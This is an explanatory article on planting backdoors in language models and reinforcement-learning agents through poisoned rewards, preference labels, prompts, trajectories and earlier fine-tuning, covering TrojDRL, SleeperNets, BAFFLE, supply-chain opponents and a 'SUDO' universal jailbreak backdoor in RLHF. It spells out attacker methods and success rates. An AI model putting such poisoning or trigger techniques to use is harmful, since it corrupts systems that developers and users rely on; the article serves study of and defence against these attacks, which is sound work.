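# Planting backdoors in language models through poisoned reinforcement-learning data

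## What a backdoor is and where an attacker can reach reinforcement learning

A backdoor in a language model is a behavior that someone plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. Otherwise, the model answers normally. Early research on backdoors dealt with classifiers, such as programs that label images, and later work moved on to models that write text. In much of that work, the attacker adds a few question-and-answer pairs to the data for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate given answers. Language models now also go through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a score determines which of them become more likely. The data for this training consist of scores, human preferences, questions without answers, or logs of attempts, so an attacker has to tamper with them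 differently.

As a harmless example, suppose an attacker wants a chat model to add the words "Fair winds" to its answer whenever "marigold" appears in the question. A model with this backdoor gives a normal reply to someone who asks how long to boil an egg, but adds "Fair winds" to the end of that reply if the question also mentions marigolds.

### Triggers, poisoned samples and success rates

In this example, "marigold" is the trigger and "Fair winds" is the planted behavior, which many papers call the payload. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology report from the US standards institute NIST, also defines a backdoor attack by a pattern in the input and the attacker-chosen behavior that the pattern triggers.

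An odd word is the simplest kind of trigger. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) lists triggers that use altered characters, inserted sentences, unusual syntax, topics, styles such as mock-Elizabethan English, and patterns spread over several turns of a conversation. Triggers based on syntax, meaning or style are harder to notice because they read as natural text.

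Vassilev and colleagues add that a trigger must be rare in normal use, or ordinary users will set it off and the owner will notice. But Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, needed a trigger that came up often in the training prompts, because they wanted clean reinforcement learning to strengthen a behavior they had planted beforehand. They chose a stock instruction from multiple-choice tests, which is common in public test sets and presumably uncommon in a customer's chat.

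The attacker plants the behavior through poisoned samples, which are training items the attacker wrote or altered. The poisoning rate is the share of all samples in a training stage that are poisoned, but papers do not always divide by that total. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. They counted poisoned examples as a share of those 4,500, so their "2%" is 90 examples, or about 0.4% of the stage.

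The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model shows the planted behavior. Sanderson and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{eval}}}\big[\pi_{\text{final}}(\mathcal{T}(x)) \in \mathcal{B}\big]$$

where $x$ is a question drawn from the test set $\mathcal{D}_{\text{eval}}$, $\mathcal{T}(x)$ is that question with the trigger added, $\pi_{\text{final}}$ is the finished model and $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of outputs that count as the planted behavior. If 90 of 100 marigold questions draw a "Fair winds", the rate is 90%.

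That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because an unpoisoned model may already misbehave on some of the test inputs. In *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a small poisoned model produced harmful output on 74.4% of triggered prompts, compared with 13.5% for the same model trained only on clean data.

Clean behavior is what the model does when the trigger is absent. Some researchers test whether the model still does its ordinary job. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to endorse a user's wrong guess after a code phrase, and accuracy on untriggered questions stayed at about 0.88. Others measure how often the model produces the payload without the trigger. The poisoned models in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) did so in at most 0.06% of samples. The term "clean accuracy" can mislead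 because Khilar uses it for the share of correct answers, while Guo and colleagues use it for how safely a model handles harmful requests that carry no trigger.

### Jailbreak prompts and always-on behavior

A backdoor trigger works only on models that somebody has trained to respond to it. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the restrictions on a model's output, can also be a strange string, but it exploits a weakness that was already there, and its author needs no access to training. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tested their trigger word on models trained on clean data and found that adding it to prompts made the answers no more harmful. A backdoor can also act as a jailbreak if the planted behavior is itself a loss of safety, as in Rando and Tramèr's attack, where one word was meant to make the model comply with any harmful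 request.

A planted behavior can also lack a trigger. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) taught models to insert the title of the Radiohead album of that name into their solutions to math problems, whatever the problem. Lai and colleagues built one version of a model that forwards the user's question to an outside server on every input, and another that does so only when a trigger is present. A spot check of random outputs quickly exposes the first version, but an auditor who does not know the trigger cannot rely on random sampling to find the second. Only the second is a backdoor in the strict sense, but experiments on always-on behavior still matter because the route into the training data is often the same.

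### How reinforcement learning changes a model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces reinforcement learning with the example of a thermostat. At each step, the thermostat reads the room's temperature and turns the heater on or off. It receives a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. The rule that turns a temperature into a choice is the policy, and the record of one attempt is a trajectory. The choices are random at first, but over many attempts training shifts the policy toward the choices that earned reward.

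For a language model, the prompt corresponds to the temperature and the whole completion to the heater switch. The policy is the model itself, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, which gives the probability of producing completion $y$ after prompt $x$. Training samples some completions, scores each one, then raises the probability of those that scored well and lowers the probability of the rest. Each completion usually gets one score as a whole, and the model is never shown a correct completion.

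The score often comes from a reward model, a second network that researchers fit to human preferences. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Rankings break down into pairs, and each pair adds this loss, a quantity that training tries to make small:

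$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ is the completion the labeler chose, and $y_r$ is the one the labeler rejected. The reward model, with adjustable weights $\theta$, gives each completion a score $r_\theta(x, y)$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\sigma(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r))$ is the predicted probability that a person prefers $y_c$ to $y_r$.

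If the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, the predicted probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If a malicious labeler swaps the two answers, the same scores give a probability of 0.12 and a loss of 2.13, and training works to close the gap. The size of the gradient with respect to that gap is one minus the predicted probability, so it is about seven times as large for the swapped pair as for the honest one. Each false label therefore affects training more than a true one that the reward model already predicts correctly, which partly explains why a small share of bad labels can matter.

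Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the usual algorithm for training the policy against a reward model. The goal, in the notation of Sanderson and colleagues with a general reference model, is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{X}}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

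Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of prompts, $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, and $y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)$ means that the policy samples the completions. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before reinforcement learning, normally the SFT model. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term measures how far the policy has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over sampled completions, and it is zero when the two models agree. The coefficient $\beta > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty for this drift. PPO increases the objective in small steps, clipping the ratio between new and old probabilities to reduce the incentive for a large change in a single update.

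The penalty also discourages backdoors, though fairly weakly. Suppose the starting model writes "Fair winds" in one answer out of a thousand. A policy that always includes the phrase, and is otherwise unchanged, has a KL of $\ln 1000$, about 6.9. With a $\beta$ of 0.05 (a value picked for illustration), the penalty is 0.35 points of reward. If the phrase starts at one in a million, the penalty only doubles. An attacker who can add a full point of reward on marigold prompts more than offsets the penalty in both cases, provided the model ever writes the phrase during training.

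Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *OR Else* (2026) traces to the DeepSeekMath paper, drops the extra network that PPO uses to predict the expected reward. The policy writes several completions for the same prompt, and each one competes with its siblings. The advantage of completion $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the number of completions in the group, $r_i$ is the reward of completion $i$, and std is the standard deviation, the typical distance of a reward from the group's mean. Training raises the probability of completions with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. Suppose two completions out of eight are right, and a right answer earns 1. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight earn the same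 reward, every numerator is zero and the group teaches nothing; implementations add a small constant to the denominator so that they never divide by zero.

GRPO runs usually take their rewards from an automatic check, called a verifiable reward. Blagoev and colleagues describe a typical one that gives full reward if the format is correct and the final answer matches, and otherwise gives nothing. They note that their attack is possible because the single number $A_i$ multiplies every token (word or piece of a word) in the completion. If a correct solution contains "Fair winds", that phrase is reinforced along with the rest, even though the check covered only the format and the final answer. Some GRPO recipes also omit the KL penalty.

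Training makes a stray phrase such as "Fair winds" more common only if solutions that contain it are right more often than solutions that don't. If the phrase turns up equally often in right and wrong solutions, the boosts and cuts to its probability cancel on average.

### Text the model imitates and text the model samples

Poisoning SFT differs from poisoning reinforcement learning mainly in who writes the completion $y$. SFT minimizes $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ for completions in a dataset, so an attacker who gets a sample into that dataset has written words the model will learn to imitate, even if it would never have produced them itself. The less likely the phrase, the larger the loss and the more strongly training raises its probability.

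In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model writes the completion $y$, so an attacker cannot insert a phrase into it directly. A phrase with a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in a completion appears in a group of eight less than 1% of the time, and the reward cannot reinforce it when it does not appear. The attacker must therefore work through the score, the prompt, or what the model already tends to say.

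Rando and Tramèr expected training with human feedback to be harder to poison than SFT because the attacker has less control during reinforcement learning. Their attacker, a dishonest labeler, can supply prompts but cannot choose the completions that the policy generates. The labeler cannot score those completions either, because the reward model does that at this stage. Their experiments supported this expectation. They corrupted the reward model easily but found it surprisingly hard to transfer the backdoor to the policy.

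Guo and colleagues go further, writing that attackers can reach reinforcement learning only through rewards or prompts, which holds for a closed training run that starts from a clean model but not in general. In the decentralized training that Blagoev and colleagues study, many computers pool their completions, so a dishonest participant can submit handwritten text, much as in SFT. Lai and colleagues instead poisoned the earlier SFT stage, and the model then sampled the planted behavior on its own. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs with no reward model, is closer to SFT because its completions come from a dataset and are not sampled from the policy during training.

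Poisoning can be harder for a defender to find in reinforcement learning than in SFT. A reviewer can search an SFT dataset for the poisoned text, but in reinforcement learning the phrase "Fair winds" may appear only in the completions the model wrote during training, not in any dataset.

### The entry points

Outsiders supply much of the training data. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers for InstructGPT, and the 31,000 prompts for its reinforcement-learning stage came from users of OpenAI's API. If the contractors had shared the ranking equally, each would have produced 2.5% of it. OpenAI kept at most 200 prompts per user ID, about 0.6% of the total. Those figures are from 2022. Lai and colleagues note that training data now comes from public datasets, crowdsourced annotations, web text and synthetic generation. An outsider can add data to any of these sources.

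The table takes the marigold example through five places where an attacker might get in.

| Entry point | What the attacker controls | What the attacker cannot control | The marigold example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations and rewards | Part of the policy's input at some steps, and the reward that comes back | Which action or completion the policy picks | Insert "marigold" into some prompts and raise the reward of any completion that contains "Fair winds" |
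| Preference labels | Some prompts, and which of two completions counts as better | The completions on offer, and the reward model's scores later on | Put "marigold" in the prompt and prefer the completion with "Fair winds" |
| Prompts | The wording of some training questions and the reference answers attached to them | The automatic check, and the completions | Write marigold questions that the model tends to solve only when it also writes "Fair winds" |
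| Trajectories from outsiders | The full text of the completions the attacker submits | The scoring rule, and the honest participants' completions | Submit correct solutions to marigold questions, each containing "Fair winds" |
| An earlier training stage | Some of the text the model imitates before reinforcement learning | The prompts, rewards and training code of the reinforcement-learning stage | Add SFT examples in which "Fair winds" follows "marigold", and wait |

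Reinforcement learning will strengthen the phrase only if it appears in some completions to marigold prompts and those completions outscore the ones without it. Most of the entry points give the attacker control over just one of these conditions, so meeting the other takes luck or ingenuity.

An attacker who controls rewards or preference labels can favor the planted behavior only when it appears in the model's completions. A labeler who wants "Fair winds" to win needs a pair in which one completion contains it, and an ordinary model will almost never produce the phrase. Rando and Tramèr's attack avoids this problem by planting compliance with harmful requests, which an unaligned model already shows fairly often, so the labeler has completions to prefer. An attacker who uploads a finished preference dataset, rather than labeling someone else's completions, can write both sides of each pair,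 but the behavior must still appear in the sampling that follows.

An attacker who works through outsiders' trajectories or earlier training stages, by contrast, has already put the phrase into the text or the model's habits, but depends on a reward that nobody has tampered with. Submitted trajectories can earn that reward by being correct. A habit left over from SFT is harder to reinforce, because a decorative "Fair winds" solves no math problem and nothing in clean reinforcement learning favors it. The server that Lai and colleagues attached to their planted behavior returned correct answers, so using it earned reward.

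An attacker who supplies only prompts controls neither the scoring nor the model's responses, and must influence both through the wording of the prompts. Guo and colleagues did this with prompts that make the model lose the reward for a correct answer if it refuses.

An attacker can poison more than one stage of training. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned SFT examples to make the model produce the backdoor behavior, and preference labels to make the reward model score that behavior highly. After PPO, either attack alone had little effect, but the two together produced the backdoor.

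## Poisoned observations and rewards: backdoors in game-playing and robot agents

The oldest way to plant a backdoor through reinforcement learning is to tamper with observations and rewards, a method that comes from research on video games and robots. By 2017, researchers knew that an image classifier would learn to mislabel any picture with a small pattern on it if some of its training pictures carried both the pattern and a false label. A game-playing agent learns by seeing a screen, picking an action and getting a reward, without any labels. Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) showed in *TrojDRL* that an attacker could falsify the screens and rewards. They call it the first such attack on a deep reinforcement learning agent, although Yang and colleagues had posted a paper on a backdoored maze-walking agent a month earlier.

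### A stamped screen and a changed reward

The attacker in TrojDRL sits between the game and the agent and can alter what passes between them, but cannot touch the agent's network or its training algorithm. At most steps the attacker does nothing. At regular intervals, the attack runs as follows:

1. The game sends its latest frames, and the attacker stamps a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in the upper left corner of the newest one. This patch is the trigger.
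2. The agent picks an action, as it would on any other frame.
3. The attacker discards the game's reward and sends +1 if the agent picked the target action, or −1 if it picked anything else.

Both numbers are within the normal range of rewards, which TrojDRL scales to between −1 and 1. Training then proceeds as usual on a mix of stamped and ordinary frames.

The −1 reward for other actions matters as much as the +1 for the target action. Training reinforces an action according to its advantage, which here is the action's expected return minus the average return in that state. If every action in a stamped frame earned a high reward, the average would rise and the target action would have little advantage. Penalizing the other actions keeps the average low.

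Kiourti and colleagues also tested a stronger attacker, such as a cloud company that runs the training for a customer. This attacker overrides the agent's choice on stamped frames, forcing the target action half the time and a different action the other half. Overriding actions made little difference in Breakout, probably because the game has only four of them. An agent exploring at random will pick the target action on about one stamped frame in four, so even an attacker who can't override actions has plenty of chances to reward it.

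The experiments covered six Atari games: Breakout, Pong, Qbert, Space Invaders, Seaquest and Crazy Climber. Stamping the trigger on 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%, was enough for a targeted attack. The poisoned agents chose the target action in 99% to 100% of triggered states and played about as well as clean agents when the trigger was absent.

For Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle, Kiourti and colleagues counted how many consecutive stamped states an agent lasted before losing a life. Agents poisoned by the weaker and stronger attackers lasted an average of 26 and 24 states, respectively, while a clean agent that saw the same stamp lasted 723. Roughly 20 states pass between hits, so a poisoned agent tended to miss the ball almost immediately. Without the stamp, the two poisoned agents lasted 621 and 660 states on average, and the clean one lasted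 613.

In the untargeted version, the attacker replaces the agent's action on each stamped frame with a random one and always sets the reward to +1, so the agent learns to act erratically when it sees the trigger. This did as much damage in Breakout, where the agent lost a life after 20 stamped states on average, but it needed more poisoned frames (80,000 in Crazy Climber).

### Why a fixed bonus can fail

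A reward of plus or minus one worked in these games, but it can fail elsewhere because later rewards also affect which action the agent chooses. Reinforcement learning trains the agent to maximize the sum of future rewards, where a reward $k$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^k$ and the discount $\gamma$ is usually a little below 1. The value of a state is the sum the agent can expect from that state on.

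Suppose that, on a stamped frame, the target action leads to a state worth 5 and the normal action leads to a state worth 20. With a discount of 0.99, the totals are

$$\text{target: } 1 + 0.99 \times 5 = 5.95 \qquad\qquad \text{normal: } -1 + 0.99 \times 20 = 18.8$$

The normal action is still far better, so the agent learns to ignore the trigger. The attacker could increase the bonus and penalty, and in this case any values above about 7.4 would change which action the agent prefers. But another state may need larger values, and a reward of 8 looks odd in a game where rewards never exceed 1.

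Raising the bonus does not always help either. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) proved that for any fixed bonus $c$ there are tasks in which the method fails. In one of their examples, an agent that doesn't take the target action loses $c$ once but reaches a state where it can earn $c$ repeatedly. Raising $c$ increases the loss and the later rewards by the same proportion, so if the discount factor is high enough, the target action never becomes the better choice.

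Their other example concerns stealth. An agent can reach the finish by a fast route or a slow one, and the slow route has one more step at which a trigger might appear and bring the bonus. Once the poisoning rate exceeds one minus the discount factor (1% for a discount factor of 0.99), the slow route yields a higher return. The agent then takes the slow route even when no trigger is present, and its owner may notice.

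### Rewards chosen after the episode

SleeperNets, the attack that Rathbun and colleagues propose, waits until the agent has finished a whole episode. The attacker then has the full record of states, actions and rewards, and can work out how much reward actually followed each step. The attacker picks a small random share of the steps, stamps the trigger on those observations, and rewrites the rewards before the agent learns from them. In its full-strength form, the new reward at a poisoned step $t$ is

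$$r_t = \pm c - \gamma \hat{V}(s_{t+1})$$

with the plus sign if the agent took the target action and the minus sign otherwise. Here $\hat{V}(s_{t+1})$ is the discounted reward that the agent went on to collect, which serves as an estimate of the next state's value.

In the example above, with $c = 1$, the attacker would set the reward to $1 - 4.95 = -3.95$ for the target action and $-1 - 19.8 = -20.8$ for the normal one. When the agent adds the discounted value of the next state, the totals come to +1 and −1, so they depend only on which action it took, not on the value of the next state. The attacker also corrects the reward on the preceding step so that arriving in a stamped state is worth exactly as much as arriving in the same state without the stamp, which removes the incentive to dawdle.

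The proof follows the same cancellation. In an idealized version where the target action earns 1 and any other action earns 0, the value of a stamped state $s_p$ under a policy $\pi$ is

$$V(s_p) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s_p)\,\big[\mathbb{1}[a = a^+] - \gamma V(s') + \gamma V(s')\big] = \pi(a^+ \mid s_p)$$

where $a^+$ is the target action, $\mathbb{1}[a = a^+]$ equals 1 for that action and 0 for all others, and $s'$ is the next state. The value of a stamped state is simply the probability that the agent takes the target action there. A policy is therefore optimal in stamped states if and only if it always takes that action. Rathbun and colleagues also prove that the value of every clean state stays the same as in the unpoisoned task, so the best policy there is the one the owner wanted.

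These theorems describe the best possible policy, which a real training run may not find. They also assume that the trigger never occurs naturally and that the attacker knows the exact value of each state. In practice, the attacker has only estimates from finished episodes.

The experiments nevertheless matched the theory closely. Rathbun and colleagues trained agents with PPO in six simulated environments, including highway driving, a small robot car and Bitcoin trading, and poisoned between 0.005% and 0.5% of the steps. SleeperNets had a 100% attack success rate in all six, and the agents kept at least 96.5% of a clean agent's return. TrojDRL, without control over the agent's actions, had a 99.8% success rate in Breakout but 57.2% in a highway-merging task. In a car-racing game its success rate was 73.0%, and the agent's ordinary return fell to about a quarter of a clean agent's.

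Cancelling future value can't be the only reason SleeperNets works. In the highway-merging task, it came close to 100% even with the $\gamma \hat{V}(s_{t+1})$ term switched off and a $c$ of 20, while TrojDRL reached only 57% with a $c$ of 40. Rathbun and colleagues attribute this to poisoning after the episode, when the attacker has more information.

The attack requires the attacker to have broken into the machine that runs the training. The rewritten rewards can also become arbitrarily large, and anyone who scans for outliers would easily find a reward of −20.8.

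### Choosing the moment and the trigger

Some steps of an episode matter much more than others, so an attacker can poison only those. In *BadRL*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2024) use a separate network to estimate where the target action would do the most harm, and place the trigger there. They report substantial damage from poisoning 0.003% of training steps. However, the attacker needs a copy of the task to train that network, and Rathbun and colleagues doubt that an outsider would have a copy of a company's private environment. Rathbun and colleagues also tested a version of BadRL with a hand-made trigger, which reached 99.3% in Breakout but 0.2% in highway merging.

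The timing of the poisoning matters too. In *TooBadRL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) poisoned an agent for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, from the start of its training. The attack success rate rose quickly, but the agent never learned to hop. Their method therefore uses a statistical test on recent scores to detect when the agent's ordinary score has stopped improving, and only then begins poisoning. It then picks the part of the observation that most influences the agent's choices, and adjusts the trigger's size to push the agent toward the target action. With PPO, this gave attack success rates of up to 98.3% in Hopper and 99.9% in Acrobot, another standard control task, with little loss of ordinary performance.

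The triggers described so far, such as a grey square in the corner of an Atari screen, do not appear in the environment naturally. *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021) studies triggers that can arise in normal play. The attacker supplies the training environment and does not need to alter any observation. In the grid world LavaWorld, the agent must reach a green square without stepping in lava. The trigger is a set of lava squares arranged in a cross or a T. When the agent sees it, the environment rewards the agent only for stepping into one of those squares.

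After 40 million frames, the agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 test episodes without the pattern and walked into the pattern in 94 of 100 episodes with it. Ashcraft and Karra expect such triggers to be harder to detect, because many detection methods look for anomalies and this pattern is an ordinary part of the world, but they did not test this. Their method also needs far more poisoned data than a stamp in the corner does, and they found that poisoning 10% to 20% of the data often worked well.

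### Poisoned recordings

The attacks above all require access to the training run or its environment. Offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset of recorded states, actions and rewards, is easier for outsiders to attack because developers often download such datasets. In *BAFFLE*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) poisoned only the dataset.

Gong and colleagues point out that lowering the rewards of good actions in states stamped with the trigger only makes those actions less attractive and does not teach the agent a bad one. The recordings may not contain any truly bad actions, since a reasonably competent policy usually produced them. The attacker therefore first trains an agent on the same data to *minimize* its return, then uses that agent to choose a bad action for each selected state. The attacker writes this action into the record, adds the trigger,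 and attaches a reward higher than 75% of those in the dataset.

The trigger for the robots sets three velocity readings to their median values, so each reading looks ordinary by itself. The trigger for a simulated self-driving car is a white patch covering less than 1% of the image.

Gong and colleagues replaced 10% of the records in three robot-control datasets and one driving dataset, then trained agents with nine offline algorithms, all of which were vulnerable. Without the trigger, performance fell by 3.4% on average. When the trigger appeared for 20 steps in a row, returns fell by 47.4% to 64.7%, depending on the task. Further training on clean data recovered at most 8.1% of performance under the trigger. *CS-GBA* (2026) combines this approach with the idea behind BadRL and poisons critical records instead of random ones.

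In BAFFLE's threat model, the attacker writes both the action and the reward, so they don't have to wait for the agent to try the target action. Someone who submits finished trajectories to a language-model training run has much the same advantage.

### An opponent that loses on purpose

*Plan2Cleanse* (2026), a paper on defending such agents, separates attacks that alter observations from attacks in which another player's behavior is the trigger. Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) introduced the second kind in *BACKDOORL*, for two-player games between simulated humanoids or four-legged robots. Their trigger was an opponent that briefly stood still. They trained one policy to win and another to fail as fast as possible, then recorded games in which the victim switched from the first to the second after seeing the trigger. They trained a single network to imitate these recordings. The trigger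 cut the victim's winning rate by 17% to 37%. But the attacker plants this backdoor by imitation and controls the whole training process, so the result is weak evidence about poisoned rewards.

*Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025; published at ICML 2026) objects that an attacker with so much access hardly needs a backdoor. Its alternative, the Supply-Chain Backdoor (SCAB), exploits the common practice of training an agent against an opponent downloaded from the internet. The opponent is malicious, but it sees only what any player sees and makes only legal moves.

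This opponent usually plays to win, but occasionally it does nothing for four steps, which is the trigger. A small network then infers the victim's moves from the changes on the screen. The opponent switches to a second policy only if the victim has responded with the planted behavior (in Pong, also four steps of doing nothing). Liu and colleagues trained this second policy to lose quickly against anyone. The opponent keeps losing until it has given up a set amount of reward, then goes back to playing to win. The attack leaves the victim's own reward signal intact and reinforces the planted behavior through the easy points that follow it.

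Liu and colleagues report that 3% corruption of the data gave success rates above 90% and cut the victim's returns by more than 80%. The 3% is the opponent's trigger injection probability, a setting that controls how often it starts a trigger, so it isn't a count of altered records. The headline results also come from favorable settings, as these figures for PPO at 3% show:

| Game | Victim's network | Attack success rate | Average return, no trigger | Average return, trigger on 30% of steps |
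|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | With long-term memory | 91.3% | 82.6 | 13.1 |
| Boxing | Last 10 frames only | 35.0% | 87.6 | 57.1 |
| Surround | With long-term memory | 83.2% | 9.0 | 0.7 |
| Pong | With long-term memory | 48.0% | 14.1 | 3.7 |
| Pong | Last 10 frames only | 34.4% | 15.3 | 9.4 |

Memory helps the attack because the victim has to connect the planted behavior to a payoff that comes later. The type of game also matters, since an opponent can influence the victim's score more in boxing than in Pong. The first victim in the table still scored 75.1 when the trigger was on for only 5% of steps, so returns collapse only if the opponent uses the trigger heavily.

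The attack can noticeably lower an agent's score even when the trigger never appears. Against an opponent that never used the trigger, the Pong agent without long-term memory averaged 18.9 after clean training and 15.3 after the attack. Liu and colleagues argue that an owner with no clean run for comparison would find either score plausible. Training the Surround agent in the table for another 128,000 steps against normal opponents lowered the attack success rate only from 83.2% to 69.5%.

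### A trigger on the floor

Physical robots are harder to attack because they usually combine several sensors. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, tested this on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that steers using a camera and a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. The attacker can place a printed patch on the floor in the camera's view, but can't control the LiDAR readings, which change from one run to the next. The resulting combination of patch and readings may therefore never have appeared in the policy's training.

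Huang and colleagues use a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to produce many patches during training instead of one. Random changes in brightness, scale and angle imitate real camera conditions. The attack poisons the 5% of steps with the largest advantages, positive or negative, since these affect the policy most. Huang and colleagues trained the policies in a simulator and then ran them on the real robot.

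Their attack succeeded in 83.5% of trials, compared with 57.0% for BadRL, 34.5% for TrojDRL and 21.3% for SleeperNets. When no patch was present, the robot still reached its goal in 89.1% of trials, compared with 91.1% for a clean policy. Replacing the family of patches with one fixed patch lowered the attack's success rate to 43.4%. Choosing the poisoned steps at random lowered it to 51.6%, which is good evidence that targeting decisive steps makes the attack more effective.

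The gap between the methods is less informative than it looks. Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who can only insert visual triggers into a small part of the training data, but their algorithm also adds a training objective that pushes the policy directly toward the desired speed and turn on triggered images. This requires control of the training code and is closer to supervised learning than to reward poisoning. The robot also chooses from a continuous range of speeds, whereas Kiourti and colleagues and Rathbun and colleagues tested their attacks on agents with a short list of actions. Still, SleeperNets fell from 100% in simulation to 21.3% on this robot, so a perfect score in a simulator, where the attacker controls the whole observation, doesn't reliably predict how well an attack will work in the real world.

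### What carries over to language models

The basic mechanism carries over to language models, but a fixed bonus can fail for a different reason. If a chat model gets one score for a whole completion, the episode ends there, so no later state can outweigh the bonus, but the rest of the score can. A labeler who adds one point for "Fair winds" will fail if answers containing the phrase lose two points for other reasons. When a model works through a long task in many steps, later states can again outweigh the bonus.

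The attacker's access is different in language-model training. TrojDRL and SleeperNets rewrite rewards at chosen steps, but language-model training often has no per-step rewards. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), for instance, a customer-service agent trained with GRPO receives a single binary reward for completing its task. The developer's code normally computes such a reward, and an attacker who could change it would already have access to the training system. BAFFLE and SCAB are closer precedents, since their attackers supply a dataset or a training partner and never access the victim's machine.

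Language models also start reinforcement learning already trained, as the agent in *Malice in Agentland* did, while most of the game agents in this section started from scratch. This partly helps the attacker. Li and colleagues had to wait for their agents to become competent before poisoning them, but a language model is competent from the start. Ashcraft and Karra likewise started with an agent that had already learned a pursuit game, and added a backdoor by training it on about 1.2 million more frames with an altered reward.

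An attacker targeting a language model can't rely on the random exploration that made TrojDRL easy. An untrained Breakout agent constantly tries all four of its actions, whereas a trained language model rarely writes an unusual phrase by chance. The tiny poisoning rates in games also depend on enormous amounts of data. TrojDRL's 0.025% still comes to 20,000 stamped frames, well over half the number of prompts in InstructGPT's reinforcement-learning stage.

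## Poisoned preference labels that pass through a reward model

Developers of chat models pay outsiders to compare answers. They don't let these outsiders rewrite rewards, but a dishonest labeler can still influence the rewards through these comparisons. Researchers began testing this in 2023 on models that were small even for the time. Rando and Tramèr ran the most thorough of the early experiments, which they posted in November 2023 and presented at ICLR in 2024.

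### A word that reverses the verdict

The attacker works as a labeler for a company that wants a harmless model. The company asks its labelers to write prompts that tempt the model into harmful answers, then choose the less harmful of two answers to each prompt. The attacker writes such prompts, adds a secret word at the end, and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. In most experiments the word was "SUDO", after the Unix command that runs a program with full privileges. Honest labelers also write harmful prompts, because the company wants examples to penalize, so searching for harmful text would not single out the poisoned preference pairs.

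The attacker wants a reward model that satisfies two inequalities:

$$r_\theta(x, y_c) > r_\theta(x, y_r)$$

$$r_\theta(x + \text{trigger},\, y_c) < r_\theta(x + \text{trigger},\, y_r)$$

As before, $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected answers, here as judged by an honest labeler. The first inequality keeps the model safe in ordinary use. Under the second, harmful answers score higher whenever the trigger is in the prompt. If both hold for prompts outside the training data, PPO should produce a policy that refuses harmful requests but complies with any that end in "SUDO". Rando and Tramèr call this a universal jailbreak backdoor. Earlier attacks on SFT aimed at narrower behavior, such as making a model write negatively about a particular person or company.

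Hiring labelers would have cost too much, so Rando and Tramèr altered a dataset of about 42,500 harmlessness comparisons that Anthropic had published in 2022. They picked pairs at random, appended the trigger to the prompt and swapped the two labels. They tested the attack on Meta's open-weight LLaMA-2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They ran SFT on each model first, then used the result both as the basis for the reward model and as the starting policy for PPO.

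### The reward model gives way first

A reward model's accuracy is the share of test pairs in which it scores the safer answer higher. A successful attack lowers accuracy on pairs that contain the trigger without changing it on clean pairs.

| Poisoning rate | 7B, clean pairs | 7B, triggered pairs | 13B, clean pairs | 13B, triggered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
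| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

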